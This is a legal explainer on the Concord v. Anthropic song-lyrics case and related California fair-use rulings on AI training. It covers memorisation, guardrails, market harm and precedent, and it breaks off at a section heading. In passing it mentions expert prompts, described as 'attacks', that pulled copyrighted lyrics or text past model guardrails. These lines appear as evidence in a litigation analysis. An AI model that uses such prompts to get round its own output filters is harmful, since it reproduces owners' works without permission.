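# What Judge Eumi Lee's fair-use ruling on song lyrics could mean for other AI copyright lawsuits

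## The lyrics lawsuit and the law it turns on

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit over song lyrics in the federal trial court in San Jose, California. A group of music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic in October 2023. They say Anthropic copied their lyrics without a licence to build its chatbot, Claude, and that Claude then gave the lyrics to people who asked for them. Anthropic's main defence is fair use, the rule in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judge Eumi Lee must decide whether Anthropic may copy lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and whether the company or the person who typed the request is legally responsible for the lyrics Claude produces. Lee heard argument on 21 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December.

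Eight music publishers from three groups, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, are suing. Music publishers hold the rights to the words and tune of a song, while record companies hold the rights to recordings. This case concerns only the words. The original complaint listed 500 songs, with performers including Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys, as samples from catalogues of millions. The number is now 499, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a summary of the publishers' request for a ruling.

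### How a lyric gets into a chatbot

Many websites carry the words to Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive", which the publishers' own expert asked Claude for. Organisations that crawl the web save copies of such pages in bulk, and the publishers allege that Anthropic took in their lyrics through two of these collections, Common Crawl and The Pile. They also allege that Anthropic then ran a tool called Newspaper over the pages to extract the main text and drop the rest, including footnotes and copyright notices. Lee set out these allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025).

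To train the model, software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After a wrong prediction, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the right token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that can write fluent English on almost any subject. In its January 2024 brief opposing the publishers' request for an injunction, Anthropic (2024) stressed that the finished model stores these numbers and keeps no library of the texts. The company also said that it had never sought out lyrics in particular, and that they were a "byproduct" of collecting web text on a large enough scale. It said the 500 songs were a minuscule fraction of the lyrics, which were a minuscule fraction of all the text.

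A model that stores no copies of texts can still reproduce one. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the adjusted numbers may make its exact words the most likely continuation, so that a model asked for a song returns its lyrics. Engineers call this memorisation. Anthropic conceded in the brief that it happens "on occasion", particularly with texts that escaped its efforts to remove duplicates. Popular lyrics seem especially likely to be memorised, since by Anthropic's account many free websites carry them. To keep memorised text from reaching users, Anthropic filters inputs and outputs and trains the model to decline such requests, measures known as guardrails. When the publishers' expert asked for "I Will Survive", Claude declined and cited copyright, but other requests got past the guardrails.

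So the publishers have two kinds of claim. The training claim concerns copies that Anthropic made on its own computers before any customer typed anything, and it could succeed even if Claude never produced a line of any song. The output claim concerns the text Claude shows users, which a court has to compare with the lyrics. Knowing Machines' *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* divides the alleged copying into the first intake of data, further copying during fine-tuning (a later round of training that shapes how the model behaves), and near-identical copies in the answers. The first two belong to the training claim.

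### Fair use, tried on one song

Copying a protected lyric infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed or a defence applies. Congress set out the fair use defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act as four factors, which a judge weighs together without a set formula. Anthropic, as the party relying on the defence, has to prove it.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Judges call a use transformative when it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's, and such a use counts towards fair use. Gloria Gaynor's audience wants the words of "I Will Survive" in order to sing, read or enjoy them. Anthropic says it used them to teach a neural network how language works, and that the lyric was "literally transformed" because software broke it into tokens and used them to derive statistical weights. The publishers say Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics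 so that it could answer requests for lyrics, which would put the copy to much the same use as the original. Most of the argument over this factor is about which description fits the evidence. Anthropic's status as a business also counts against it here, though the Supreme Court has accepted many commercial uses as fair.

The second factor, the nature of the work, slightly favors the publishers because song lyrics are creative writing, which copyright protects more strongly than a table of facts. Anthropic replied that this factor rarely decides the outcome, and an appeals court had said the same in the litigation over Google's scanning of books.

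Courts also consider how much of a work was copied. If the lyric of "I Will Survive" was in the data, Anthropic presumably copied all of it, but courts have excused the copying of whole works where the new use required it. The examples in Anthropic's brief include a search engine that copied essentially every image on the internet and a searchable database of millions of books. The comparison is imperfect because a book-search service shows users snippets or page references, whereas the publishers say that Claude showed users the lyrics themselves.

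The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work or on its value, and a song can lose money in three ways. The first is what lawyers call market substitution, in which someone who would have read the words on a licensed lyrics site may get them from Claude instead. The publishers already license lyrics to services such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, so they can point to a working market. The second is the loss of the fee that Anthropic might have paid for permission to train on the song. A judge who counts this as harm partly assumes the answer, because if training is fair use, nobody owes a fee and losing it is no legal harm. The third is market dilution, the loss a songwriter suffers when machine-written songs flood the market and people want fewer human ones. This can happen without any copy of "I Will Survive."

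A judge can apply the same four factors to the output claim and reach a different answer. Giving a fan the full lyrics of "I Will Survive" does what a licensed lyrics site does, so it is hard to call that a new purpose, regardless of whether training has one. This may be why Anthropic put little weight on defending verbatim lyrics in 2024. It called them a "bug" and focused instead on who did the copying.

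### Who made the copy?

Copyright lawyers distinguish direct infringement, where the defendant does the copying, from secondary infringement, where the defendant is liable for someone else's copying. Any copying during training was direct, because Anthropic ran the computers. The two sides disagree about which category applies to outputs.

Anthropic argued that a direct infringer must be the one whose conduct causes the copy, a requirement known as volitional conduct, and that the person typing the prompt fits that description better than the company does. Its best precedent was a 2008 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York on Cablevision, a cable operator that let subscribers record television programmes on hard drives at its premises. The court held that the subscribers made those copies because they chose what to record. One weakness in the analogy is that Cablevision customers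 chose from programmes they knew were there and got an exact recording every time, while Claude's output depends heavily on what Anthropic put into it and how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic cited this unpredictability in its own defence, saying that a system that cannot reliably reproduce a song is nothing like a service that stores complete copies and plays them on demand.

Anthropic also said that, as of January 2024, the only people known to have extracted these lyrics were the publishers and their agents. The publishers' own expert had called some of the prompts "attacks". A copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright, so on this view there had been no infringement.

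If the user is the one who copies, the publishers need to prove secondary liability, which comes in two forms. Contributory infringement requires that the defendant knew of another person's infringement and either materially contributed to it or induced it. Vicarious infringement requires that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. Both forms require that someone else actually infringed, which in this case means that a real user obtained a lyric.

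### What one judge can settle

Both sides have asked Lee for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. A judge may grant it only when there is no genuine dispute over a material fact, meaning one that could change the result. If the parties agree on what Anthropic did with "I Will Survive" and disagree only about whether the law excuses it, Lee can rule. If they disagree about whether Claude ever showed the song to an ordinary customer, and the answer matters, a jury must decide that question. Lee may also grant judgment on some claims and leave others for trial, or deny both sides' requests. A federal judge in Delaware denied both sides' requests in 2023 in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a dispute over copying legal text to train an AI product.

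Lee's ruling will bind Anthropic and the publishers but no other judge, not even her colleagues in the same courthouse. Federal trial judges must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for their region, which for California is the Ninth Circuit. Rulings by other trial judges, and by appeals courts elsewhere, are persuasive authority, which a judge may follow if the reasoning is convincing and ignore if it is not.

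In her October 2025 order, Lee took her tests for secondary infringement from the Ninth Circuit as settled law. Anthropic urged her to follow *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a decision by another trial judge in her district. She declined because she found the allegations in that case thinner and about a different kind of conduct. She found a third judge's decision, in a case against Meta, "instructive". On fair use, Lee has two June 2025 rulings by California trial judges to consider, but she does not have to follow either. The two rulings did not fully agree, as The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) noted. An appeal from her decision would go to the Ninth Circuit, and a ruling there would bind every federal trial judge in California and eight other western states.

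### From Nashville to San Jose

The publishers sued Anthropic in Nashville on 18 October 2023, and the case later moved to California. They claimed direct, contributory and vicarious copyright infringement, and accused Anthropic of removing copyright management information, such as a work's title, author and copyright notice. A month after suing, they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order restraining a defendant until the case is over. The injunction would have required effective guardrails on Claude's answers and barred Anthropic from using the publishers' lyrics to train future models.

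Anthropic objected that it had no relevant connection to Tennessee. In June 2024 the Nashville court agreed that it lacked jurisdiction over the company and sent the case to California without ruling on the injunction. Lee took it over that August. The move also put the case under a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit instead of the Sixth.

The two sides settled the guardrails half of the request by agreement. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Lee approved on 2 January 2025, requires Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails and apply comparable ones to new models. Anthropic may change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If lyrics still get through, the publishers can complain in writing, and Anthropic must investigate and either explain in detail how it will fix the problem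 or state clearly that it will not. The publishers may then go back to Lee. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement did not resolve the dispute over training.

On 25 March 2025 Lee refused the other half of the request, a ban on using the publishers' lyrics to train AI. The ban would have reached far beyond the 500 listed songs, to hundreds of thousands of works, including ones the publishers had yet to acquire, and Lee doubted that anyone could enforce it. More importantly, the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, which MediaPost's *Judge Won't Prohibit Anthropic From Using Lyrics To Train AI* explains as injury that money could not put right. *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, points out that most of their evidence of damage to reputation came from Claude's answers, which the guardrails agreement had already dealt with.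 On lost licensing income, Lee found no specifics about how Anthropic's training had hurt the publishers' dealings with other AI developers, and TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* quotes her at length on this point.

Lee refused the injunction because she found no irreparable harm, so she did not consider who was likely to win and did not rule on fair use. She mentioned fair use only when explaining why lost training fees could not justify an injunction. In a passage that Barry Sookman (2025) reproduces, she called it "an open question" whether training on copyrighted material is infringement or fair use. She wrote that the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market while the "threshold question of fair use remains unsettled". This circularity in the fourth factor helped Anthropic in March 2025 because the publishers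 were asking for relief before anyone had established the right.

A day later Lee also dismissed the contributory, vicarious and copyright-information claims, but she let the publishers try again. The complaint had said that unnamed users might ask Claude for lyrics, and she required it to allege an infringement by a specific person. At the hearing the publishers had seemed to accept that their own side had produced at least some of their examples. Lee did not decide whether a prompt by a publisher's investigator could ever establish infringement.

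The publishers rewrote their complaint to focus on the guardrails. They now alleged that Anthropic had built its filters after detecting specific instances of infringement, and had collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including lyrics, to improve the filters. They also alleged that Anthropic received a notice each time a request for lyrics triggered a filter. On 6 October 2025 Lee held that these allegations were enough because, if true, they meant Anthropic knew of particular infringements by particular users. An AI company's filter records can therefore become evidence of knowledge, even though a company without a filter would presumably look worse in every other respect.

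On vicarious infringement, Lee accepted that Anthropic had a direct financial interest, because the publishers alleged that it collected payment both when a user asked for lyrics and when Claude supplied them. The copyright-information claim also survived. The publishers alleged that Anthropic's co-founders had preferred the tool Newspaper to another, jusText, because Newspaper removed copyright notices more thoroughly, and that some of the co-founders knew language models tend to memorise and repeat text.

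Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* used as a pull quote Lee's statement that Anthropic "had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement". In the order, the words "Based on these allegations" come just before that statement. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether they support a legal case. Anthropic denied the allegations, and Lee left that dispute for later. The website AI Musicpreneur reports that the publishers have since dropped the vicarious claim, after a Supreme Court decision narrowed secondary liability. Anthropic never asked Lee to dismiss the direct infringement claim.

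## June 2025: two California rulings on AI training that disagreed

In June 2025, two judges from Lee's own district ruled, two days apart, on whether an AI company may train a language model on copyrighted books without permission. Judge William Alsup ruled broadly for Anthropic on training but sent it to trial over how it had collected the books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that such training would probably be illegal in most cases and that the authors suing Meta had argued poorly. The judges disagreed most over the fourth fair-use factor, market harm, especially over whether competition from new machine-written works counts.

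### Pirated books and bought ones

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Alsup's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), sets out the facts. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, mostly from Library Genesis (LibGen). In 2024 it instead bought millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned files together in a permanent "research library" and picked books from it for training.

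Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta. According to Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Meta first tried to license books for its Llama models, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But the company found that the right to license books for AI training mostly belonged to individual authors rather than publishers. In spring 2023, after raising the question with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on LibGen instead. It later downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries.

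### Purpose, nature and amount

Both judges sided with the companies on the purpose of the copying. The plaintiffs in Bartz had compared training a model with teaching a person to read and write, and said they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but saw no reason why Anthropic should pay, since people don't pay each time they remember a book or draw on it to write something new. He called the use "spectacularly" transformative, even though he assumed in the plaintiffs' favour that the models had memorised their books almost word for word.

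Chhabria also found training highly transformative, but he did not think it resembled reading. People read Díaz for entertainment or education, whereas a model guesses missing words billions of times and becomes a tool that anyone can use to edit an email, translate a passage or write code. This difference helped Meta on the first factor, because a tool that helps people create new expression serves a new purpose. It counted against AI companies when Chhabria later considered the market, because the same tool can produce many competing works. He added in a footnote that training a model designed to produce substitutes for the works it learned from could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one.

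Meta expected between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. Chhabria thought this commercial motive was relevant but not enough to turn the first fair-use factor against the company.

Both judges found that the second factor, the nature of the work, favored the authors, but neither let it decide the case. Chhabria's reasoning is relevant to lyrics because Meta argued, much as Anthropic does, that it had taken only statistical information from the text. He replied that those statistics concern word choice, word order and syntax, which are how writers express themselves.

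Both judges excused the copying of whole books. Alsup reasoned that a model needs billions of words, so using any one book was about as reasonable as using any other. Chhabria observed that a whole book trains a model better than half a book. They cared more about how much of the text reached the public, which was hardly any in both cases.

### Whether piracy defeats the defence

Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use from training. Anthropic had kept the files even after deciding never to train on them. He held that building a general library from pirated copies was not transformative and that each pirated copy displaced a sale. All four fair-use factors weighed against the company on the pirated library. He held that scanning the print books was fair use because Anthropic had paid for each one and merely replaced paper with a digital file. In a passage that did not decide the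 case, he also doubted that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when they could have bought it.

Chhabria found that Meta's downloading of the books was transformative because its purpose was to train Llama, which was itself transformative. He wrote that rejecting fair use simply because the downloads were piracy would assume the answer, since fair-use analysis determines whether the copying was unlawful. He would have given the books' source more weight if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate libraries, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that.

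Different facts explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic kept pirated books that it had no plans to train on, while Meta employees testified that they knew of no downloads made for anything but training and related experiments. But the judges also disagreed on the law. Alsup thought a person who copies a textbook from a pirate site has already infringed, whatever they do with it later. Chhabria thought it would almost certainly be fair use for a researcher to download pirated books in order to write about pirate libraries.

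### Lost sales and lost fees

Neither set of authors could show that AI output was replacing their books in the market. The Bartz authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed filters between the model and the public. If users had seen infringing text, he wrote, "Authors would have a different case." In the Meta case, the company's expert used prompts designed to make Llama reproduce its training data and could extract no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. The authors' own expert reached that limit in 60% of tests, using the version of Llama most likely to reproduce its training data. Chhabria compared this with Google's book search, which an appeals court had allowed even though users could piece together as much as 16% of a book from snippets.

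Neither judge decided a claim about a model's output. Both relied on the near-absence of copied output when they approved the training, which makes their rulings less useful to Anthropic in a case where the publishers say that Claude gave out lyrics. Even a short copied passage looks worse for a song than for a novel, because fifty words are a tiny part of a Díaz novel but can be a whole verse of a pop song. Chhabria noted that a short extract may matter a great deal if it is the heart of the work.

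Both judges ruled against the authors on lost training fees. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop. Anthropic had emailed major publishers about licences in 2024 and let the talks lapse, while another technology company soon reached a deal with one publisher. Alsup nevertheless held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to that market. Chhabria reasoned that counting an unpaid fee would be circular. He relied on a Ninth Circuit decision, which also binds Lee, for the rule that losing a fee for a transformative use does not count. If Lee found that training on lyrics was not transformative, that rule would not stop her from counting the music publishers' lost fees.

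### A flood of new books

The Bartz plaintiffs also predicted that AI training would lead to an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed they were right and held that it made no difference. He compared their complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well because they might grow up to compete with them. In his view, the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition. On that reading, even strong evidence of market dilution cannot help an author.

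Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because teaching a child to write does not give one person the means to generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He reasoned that a machine-written romance substitutes for a human-written one when someone buys it instead, even if it copies nothing. Courts had rarely needed to consider this kind of substitution because they had compared an original with a single new work, which does little damage as a competitor, and not with the millions that a language model can produce.

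Both judges addressed *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 Ninth Circuit decision that binds them and Lee. Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console, and the court thought this was probably fair use even though the two companies' games would compete. Alsup cited the decision to support his view that copyright does not shield authors from competition. Chhabria read it more narrowly, reasoning that Accolade's games gained nothing from the creative expression in Sega's code, whereas a language model writes better because it has learned from the expression in books. His reading seems closer to the decision, which excused the copying because Accolade was after the functional parts of the code. Lee can adopt either reading until the Ninth Circuit chooses between them.

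Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had hardly mentioned dilution. They left it out of their complaint and out of their own request for summary judgment. Their evidence was an expert's brief discussion of reports that AI-written books were flooding Amazon. Meta had an expert who found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales, at least in the short period afterwards. Meta bore the burden of proving fair use, but once it had produced this evidence the authors needed some of their own. Chhabria listed the questions they had left unanswered:

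1. Can Llama itself, and not just some AI model, write such books, or will it soon be able to?
2. Do the AI-written books compete with these authors' books? A machine-written thriller may take no readers from Silverman's memoir.
3. How many sales does the competition cost, and is the loss likely to grow?
4. How much worse is the threat because developers can copy the authors' books than it would be if they could not?

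The last question is probably the hardest, because it requires estimating how well a model would write if it had never learned from copyrighted books. But Chhabria used a model trained on no copyrighted books as his comparison, and under the fourth factor courts consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. A company therefore cannot escape liability merely by showing that thirteen authors' books made little difference to its model. Anthropic's point that the publishers' songs were a minuscule fraction of its data would face the same difficulty.

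Chhabria expected AI to hurt some writers more than others. He thought Agatha Christie's readers would stay loyal, but that AI might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. News articles and gardening guides seemed to him more exposed than novels. He included songs among the things AI could flood the market with, but did not analyse lyrics.

He also set a low bar for getting past summary judgment, writing that the fourth factor would have had to go to a jury if the authors had offered any evidence that could lead a jury to side with them on dilution. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) described the ruling as a roadmap for future plaintiffs. The California lawyer Rey Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, likewise advised plaintiffs to build market evidence, particularly on dilution. The music publishers asked Lee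 for judgment nine months after Chhabria's ruling and have offered some evidence of this kind.

Chhabria called it "nonsense" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would halt the technology. He said the companies would pay for licences or use works that are out of copyright. Fair use might still apply, in his view, where a model served a non-profit purpose such as medical research, or where machine-written works were unlikely to compete with the plaintiff's.

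How much weight Chhabria's view of dilution deserves is debatable. The authors lost, so he did not need to accept the theory to decide the case, and another judge may treat his discussion of it as commentary. Alsup did have to reject the theory, because he had assumed that AI training would lead to a flood of competing works. But he spent only one paragraph on it, while Chhabria answered the main objections at length. One objection, from Meta and a group of law professors, was that a model's output should count as market harm only if it infringes. Chhabria replied that books that copy nothing can still take sales and so reduce the incentive to write, which is the harm copyright exists to prevent.

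### The Copyright Office's view

Music organisations were already urging the idea of market dilution on the US Copyright Office by the end of 2023, well before Chhabria's ruling, as the Office studied AI training. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, told the Office to consider the market for that type of work, not just the single work. Anthropic argued that the question was whether a use replaces the original, and that a more competitive marketplace is not enough.

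The U.S. Copyright Office sided with the music organisations on 9 May 2025, about six weeks before the two rulings. Its report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory" but pointed out that the statute covers any effect on the potential market. If thousands of AI-written romances go on sale, the Office reasoned, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones on which the model trained. In music, it added, streaming services pay royalties out of shared pools, so any share earned by an AI-generated song leaves less for everyone else. The Office cited a man whom prosecutors had charged with collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case shows that someone can drain a royalty pool with AI music, but fraudulent streams are not evidence of whether listeners would choose it.

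The Office disagreed with the position that both judges would later take on training fees. It thought unlicensed training should count against a company wherever licences are available or likely to be, and it named the major record companies among the owners whose catalogues would be easier to license. It also rejected the comparison with human learning that Alsup would adopt, because students may not copy every book in a library either. It thought knowingly using pirated sources should weigh against fair use but not rule it out, a position between those of the two rulings.

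Judges do not have to follow the Office, and it published the document in odd circumstances. Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* reports that the "pre-publication version" came out less than 24 hours before the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed. Manatt thought it should still have some persuasive authority. The Office promised a final version and expected no substantive changes, according to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny* (2025), but had not issued one when HHR Art Law (2025) wrote about it that July. Another firm, Lowenstein, made the more serious objection that the Office's statements on dilution appear in neither controlling case law nor the Copyright Act. Chhabria's opinion has since given the dilution theory some support from a court, but Lee does not have to follow that opinion.

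### A $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library, and its potential damages rose sharply once the three authors could sue on behalf of other copyright owners. Statutory damages for ordinary infringement start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 books the settlement eventually covered, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. In August 2025, the two sides agreed that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before costs and fees.

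Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, after the previous judge retired, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives her reasons. By April, owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the listed books. They give up their legal claims over Anthropic's past copying of those books, including for training, and Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. They keep any claims over Claude's outputs and any over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the settlement.

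Anthropic had already won on training and paid to avoid a trial over how it got the books. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the settlement sets no precedent. Because the settlement ended the case, it kept Alsup's reasoning on training from reaching the Ninth Circuit through an ordinary appeal.

### What remains of Kadrey

Chhabria's ruling on training covers only the thirteen authors, and their case continues on other claims. Two days after that ruling he dismissed their claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that protects copyright notices and similar information. He explained that the claim failed because Meta's copying was fair use (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2025). The music publishers have a copyright-information claim against Anthropic, which might also fail if Lee finds fair use.

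The authors' remaining claims are about uploading. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default sends pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest. The authors say Meta distributed their books this way. In March 2026 Chhabria let them add a claim that Meta contributed to infringement by the people who received the pieces. He called the request "vexing" because they could have made it in November 2024, according to an order quoted by TorrentFreak. He allowed it because other authors might otherwise lose the chance to bring the claim, the Daily Journal reported. The Supreme Court's recent *Cox* decision on secondary liability may not help Meta much. MLex notes that *Cox* concerned what an internet provider's subscribers did with BitTorrent, while the authors complain about Meta's own use of it.

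The parties are still gathering evidence on these claims. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent the pirate libraries, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). The authors' summary judgment brief is due on 11 December 2026 and Chhabria will hear argument on 25 February 2027, under a March 2026 schedule given in AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*.

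Chhabria may get another chance to rule on training in newer lawsuits. On 22 October 2026 he found that a class action by Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette and other publishers was related to Kadrey (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related*, 2026). Six days later he found that three more author suits were also related (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta*, 2026). If any of these plaintiffs challenge the training and bring the market evidence he found missing in Kadrey, he could rule for them without contradicting that decision.

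The thirteen authors also want the Ninth Circuit to review the fair-use ruling. Their case is unfinished, so they need permission to appeal before a final judgment. They asked Chhabria for it, arguing that other judges had already reached different answers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The appeals court in Philadelphia was the first to rule on AI training, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*.

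## March to September 2026: the two sides' arguments about training on lyrics

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 23 March, the music publishers asked Lee to hold that Anthropic directly infringed their copyrights in all 499 songs, both by training Claude on the lyrics and through the lyrics Claude produced, and that fair use excuses neither. They did not ask her to decide the copyright-information claim or Anthropic's other defences, so even a complete win would leave those for later, along with damages.

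Anthropic responded on 20 April with its own request for summary judgment, which PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises. The company wants Lee to rule that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not Anthropic, make any copies that appear in Claude's answers. It also wants judgment on the copyright-information claim and the two secondary claims, contributory and vicarious. Anthropic says the publishers had dropped those two the night before.

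The dropped claims helped delay the hearing, which Lee had set for 15 July. She also had to coordinate the case with two newer suits against Anthropic, one by the same publishers and one by the music company BMG. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright suits, she put the case on hold for 90 days without either side asking her to. Anthropic had asked for a pause only in the publishers' second suit. The hearing moved to 21 October, and by then the appeals court in Philadelphia had ruled on AI training in *Ross*.

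The second suit also narrows what Lee has to decide in the lyrics case. Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) explains that the publishers argue about pirated sources in the second suit. The briefs in the lyrics case are mainly about why Anthropic copied the lyrics and how the copying affected the market for them.

### A photograph of Prince

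In their argument about the purpose of the use, the publishers rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. Andy Warhol had made a silkscreen from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. After Warhol's death, his foundation licensed an image of the silkscreen to a magazine as a picture of Prince, and Goldsmith could have licensed her photograph for the same use. The Court held that the first fair-use factor favoured her, even though Warhol's picture looked different and might carry a different message.

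To count as transformative, a use therefore needs a further purpose or a different character, not just new expression. The difference is a matter of degree, and a judge must weigh it against the commercial nature of the use. If the copy and the original have much the same purpose and the copier is making money, the first factor will probably go against the copier unless there is some other justification. The Court was partly protecting the owner's right to license adaptations, since nobody would need permission to film a novel if any new meaning made a use transformative.

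The publishers call the Warhol decision a "sea change" and want Lee to be wary of older cases. Outside groups that support Anthropic disagree in friend-of-the-court briefs, which let people who are not parties advise a judge. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from a digital-rights group, points out that the Court reaffirmed its earlier fair-use decisions. These include *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which allowed Google to copy thousands of lines of Oracle's code to build the Android phone system. *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), from three technology trade groups, argues that the Warhol image served the same purpose as the photograph in the same market, while Google used the code in a "distinct and different computing environment".

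Anthropic compares Claude to Android in *Google v. Oracle*, while the publishers compare the lyrics to Goldsmith's photograph in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*. Both comparisons have some basis, because Claude is a new kind of product but can also give people the words to a song.

### Why Anthropic copied the lyrics

The publishers say Lee should ask what Anthropic did with lyrics, not with text in general. They say there is no evidence that song lyrics gave Claude its ability to write software or interpret X-rays. In August they wrote that Anthropic "cannot argue with a straight face" that it copied "American Pie" and "What a Wonderful World" to teach Claude to code (quoted in MLex, *Music publishers say Claude AI does not ‘transform’ copied lyrics*, 2026).

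The publishers say the lyrics taught Claude to produce lyrics, whether by reciting the originals, mixing them with other text, or writing new songs. They argue that each kind of output serves the same purpose as a songwriter's work. For instance, an advertiser who needs a jingle could ask Claude for one instead of paying a songwriter whose work Claude learned from.

They also say Anthropic's records show that it trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them. They filed the March motion with parts blacked out, and a fuller public version followed on 22 September. The motion deals separately with copying the lyrics and training Claude to output them. Evidence about the training would probably hurt Anthropic more. A company that collects billions of web pages will pick up songs without anyone choosing them, but training a model to recite lyrics well is harder to call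 an accident.

In its last brief, filed on 8 September and summarised in PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic instead says it had to collect essentially all the text publicly available on the internet to build a general-purpose model. It repeats its 2024 argument that lyrics were a by-product, a tiny part of hundreds of billions of words. It adds that supplying lyrics cannot have been the purpose, because lyrics are free online and Claude has guardrails against reproducing them. In April, Anthropic had told Lee that lyrics helped Claude "understand human language", according to PYMNTS.

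CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice add that a company wanting to supply lyrics would build a database, which is far simpler than a neural network and needs much less computing power. This is a good reason to doubt that supplying lyrics was the main purpose of training Claude, but Anthropic may still have wanted a general assistant that could also answer questions about songs.

The publishers reply that Anthropic's stated intentions do not settle the matter. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court called the inquiry objective and told judges to look at how the original was used. That standard also weakens some of the publishers' own evidence, because internal records of what Anthropic hoped Claude would do are evidence of intent. On an objective test, what Claude did with lyrics, and how often, should matter more than either side's account of Anthropic's motives.

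Concord Music Group and the other publishers ask why Anthropic could not leave lyrics out of its training data if they were such a small part of it. Anthropic says it does not need them. Alsup's reasoning in the Bartz case suggests one answer, that every copyright owner could make the same argument. No single book or song contributes much to a model, but a developer that left out each one for that reason would have nothing to train on. The publishers' better point may be that lyrics are a recognisable category, which Anthropic could remove or pay for without affecting the rest of the data.

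They also argue more broadly that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and that Claude needs no encouragement. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice note that the same court said this rule does not stop people from copyrighting works they make with AI. EFF compares Claude to a camera, which people once thought too mechanical for art, and says the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works made with AI help.

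The comparison with a camera seems strained when a user types one line and gets a finished song. But the publishers' argument has a bigger problem, because courts have approved copying for image search and plagiarism-detection software. Neither produces new works, so fair use cannot depend only on whether the copying encourages human authorship.

### One use or two?

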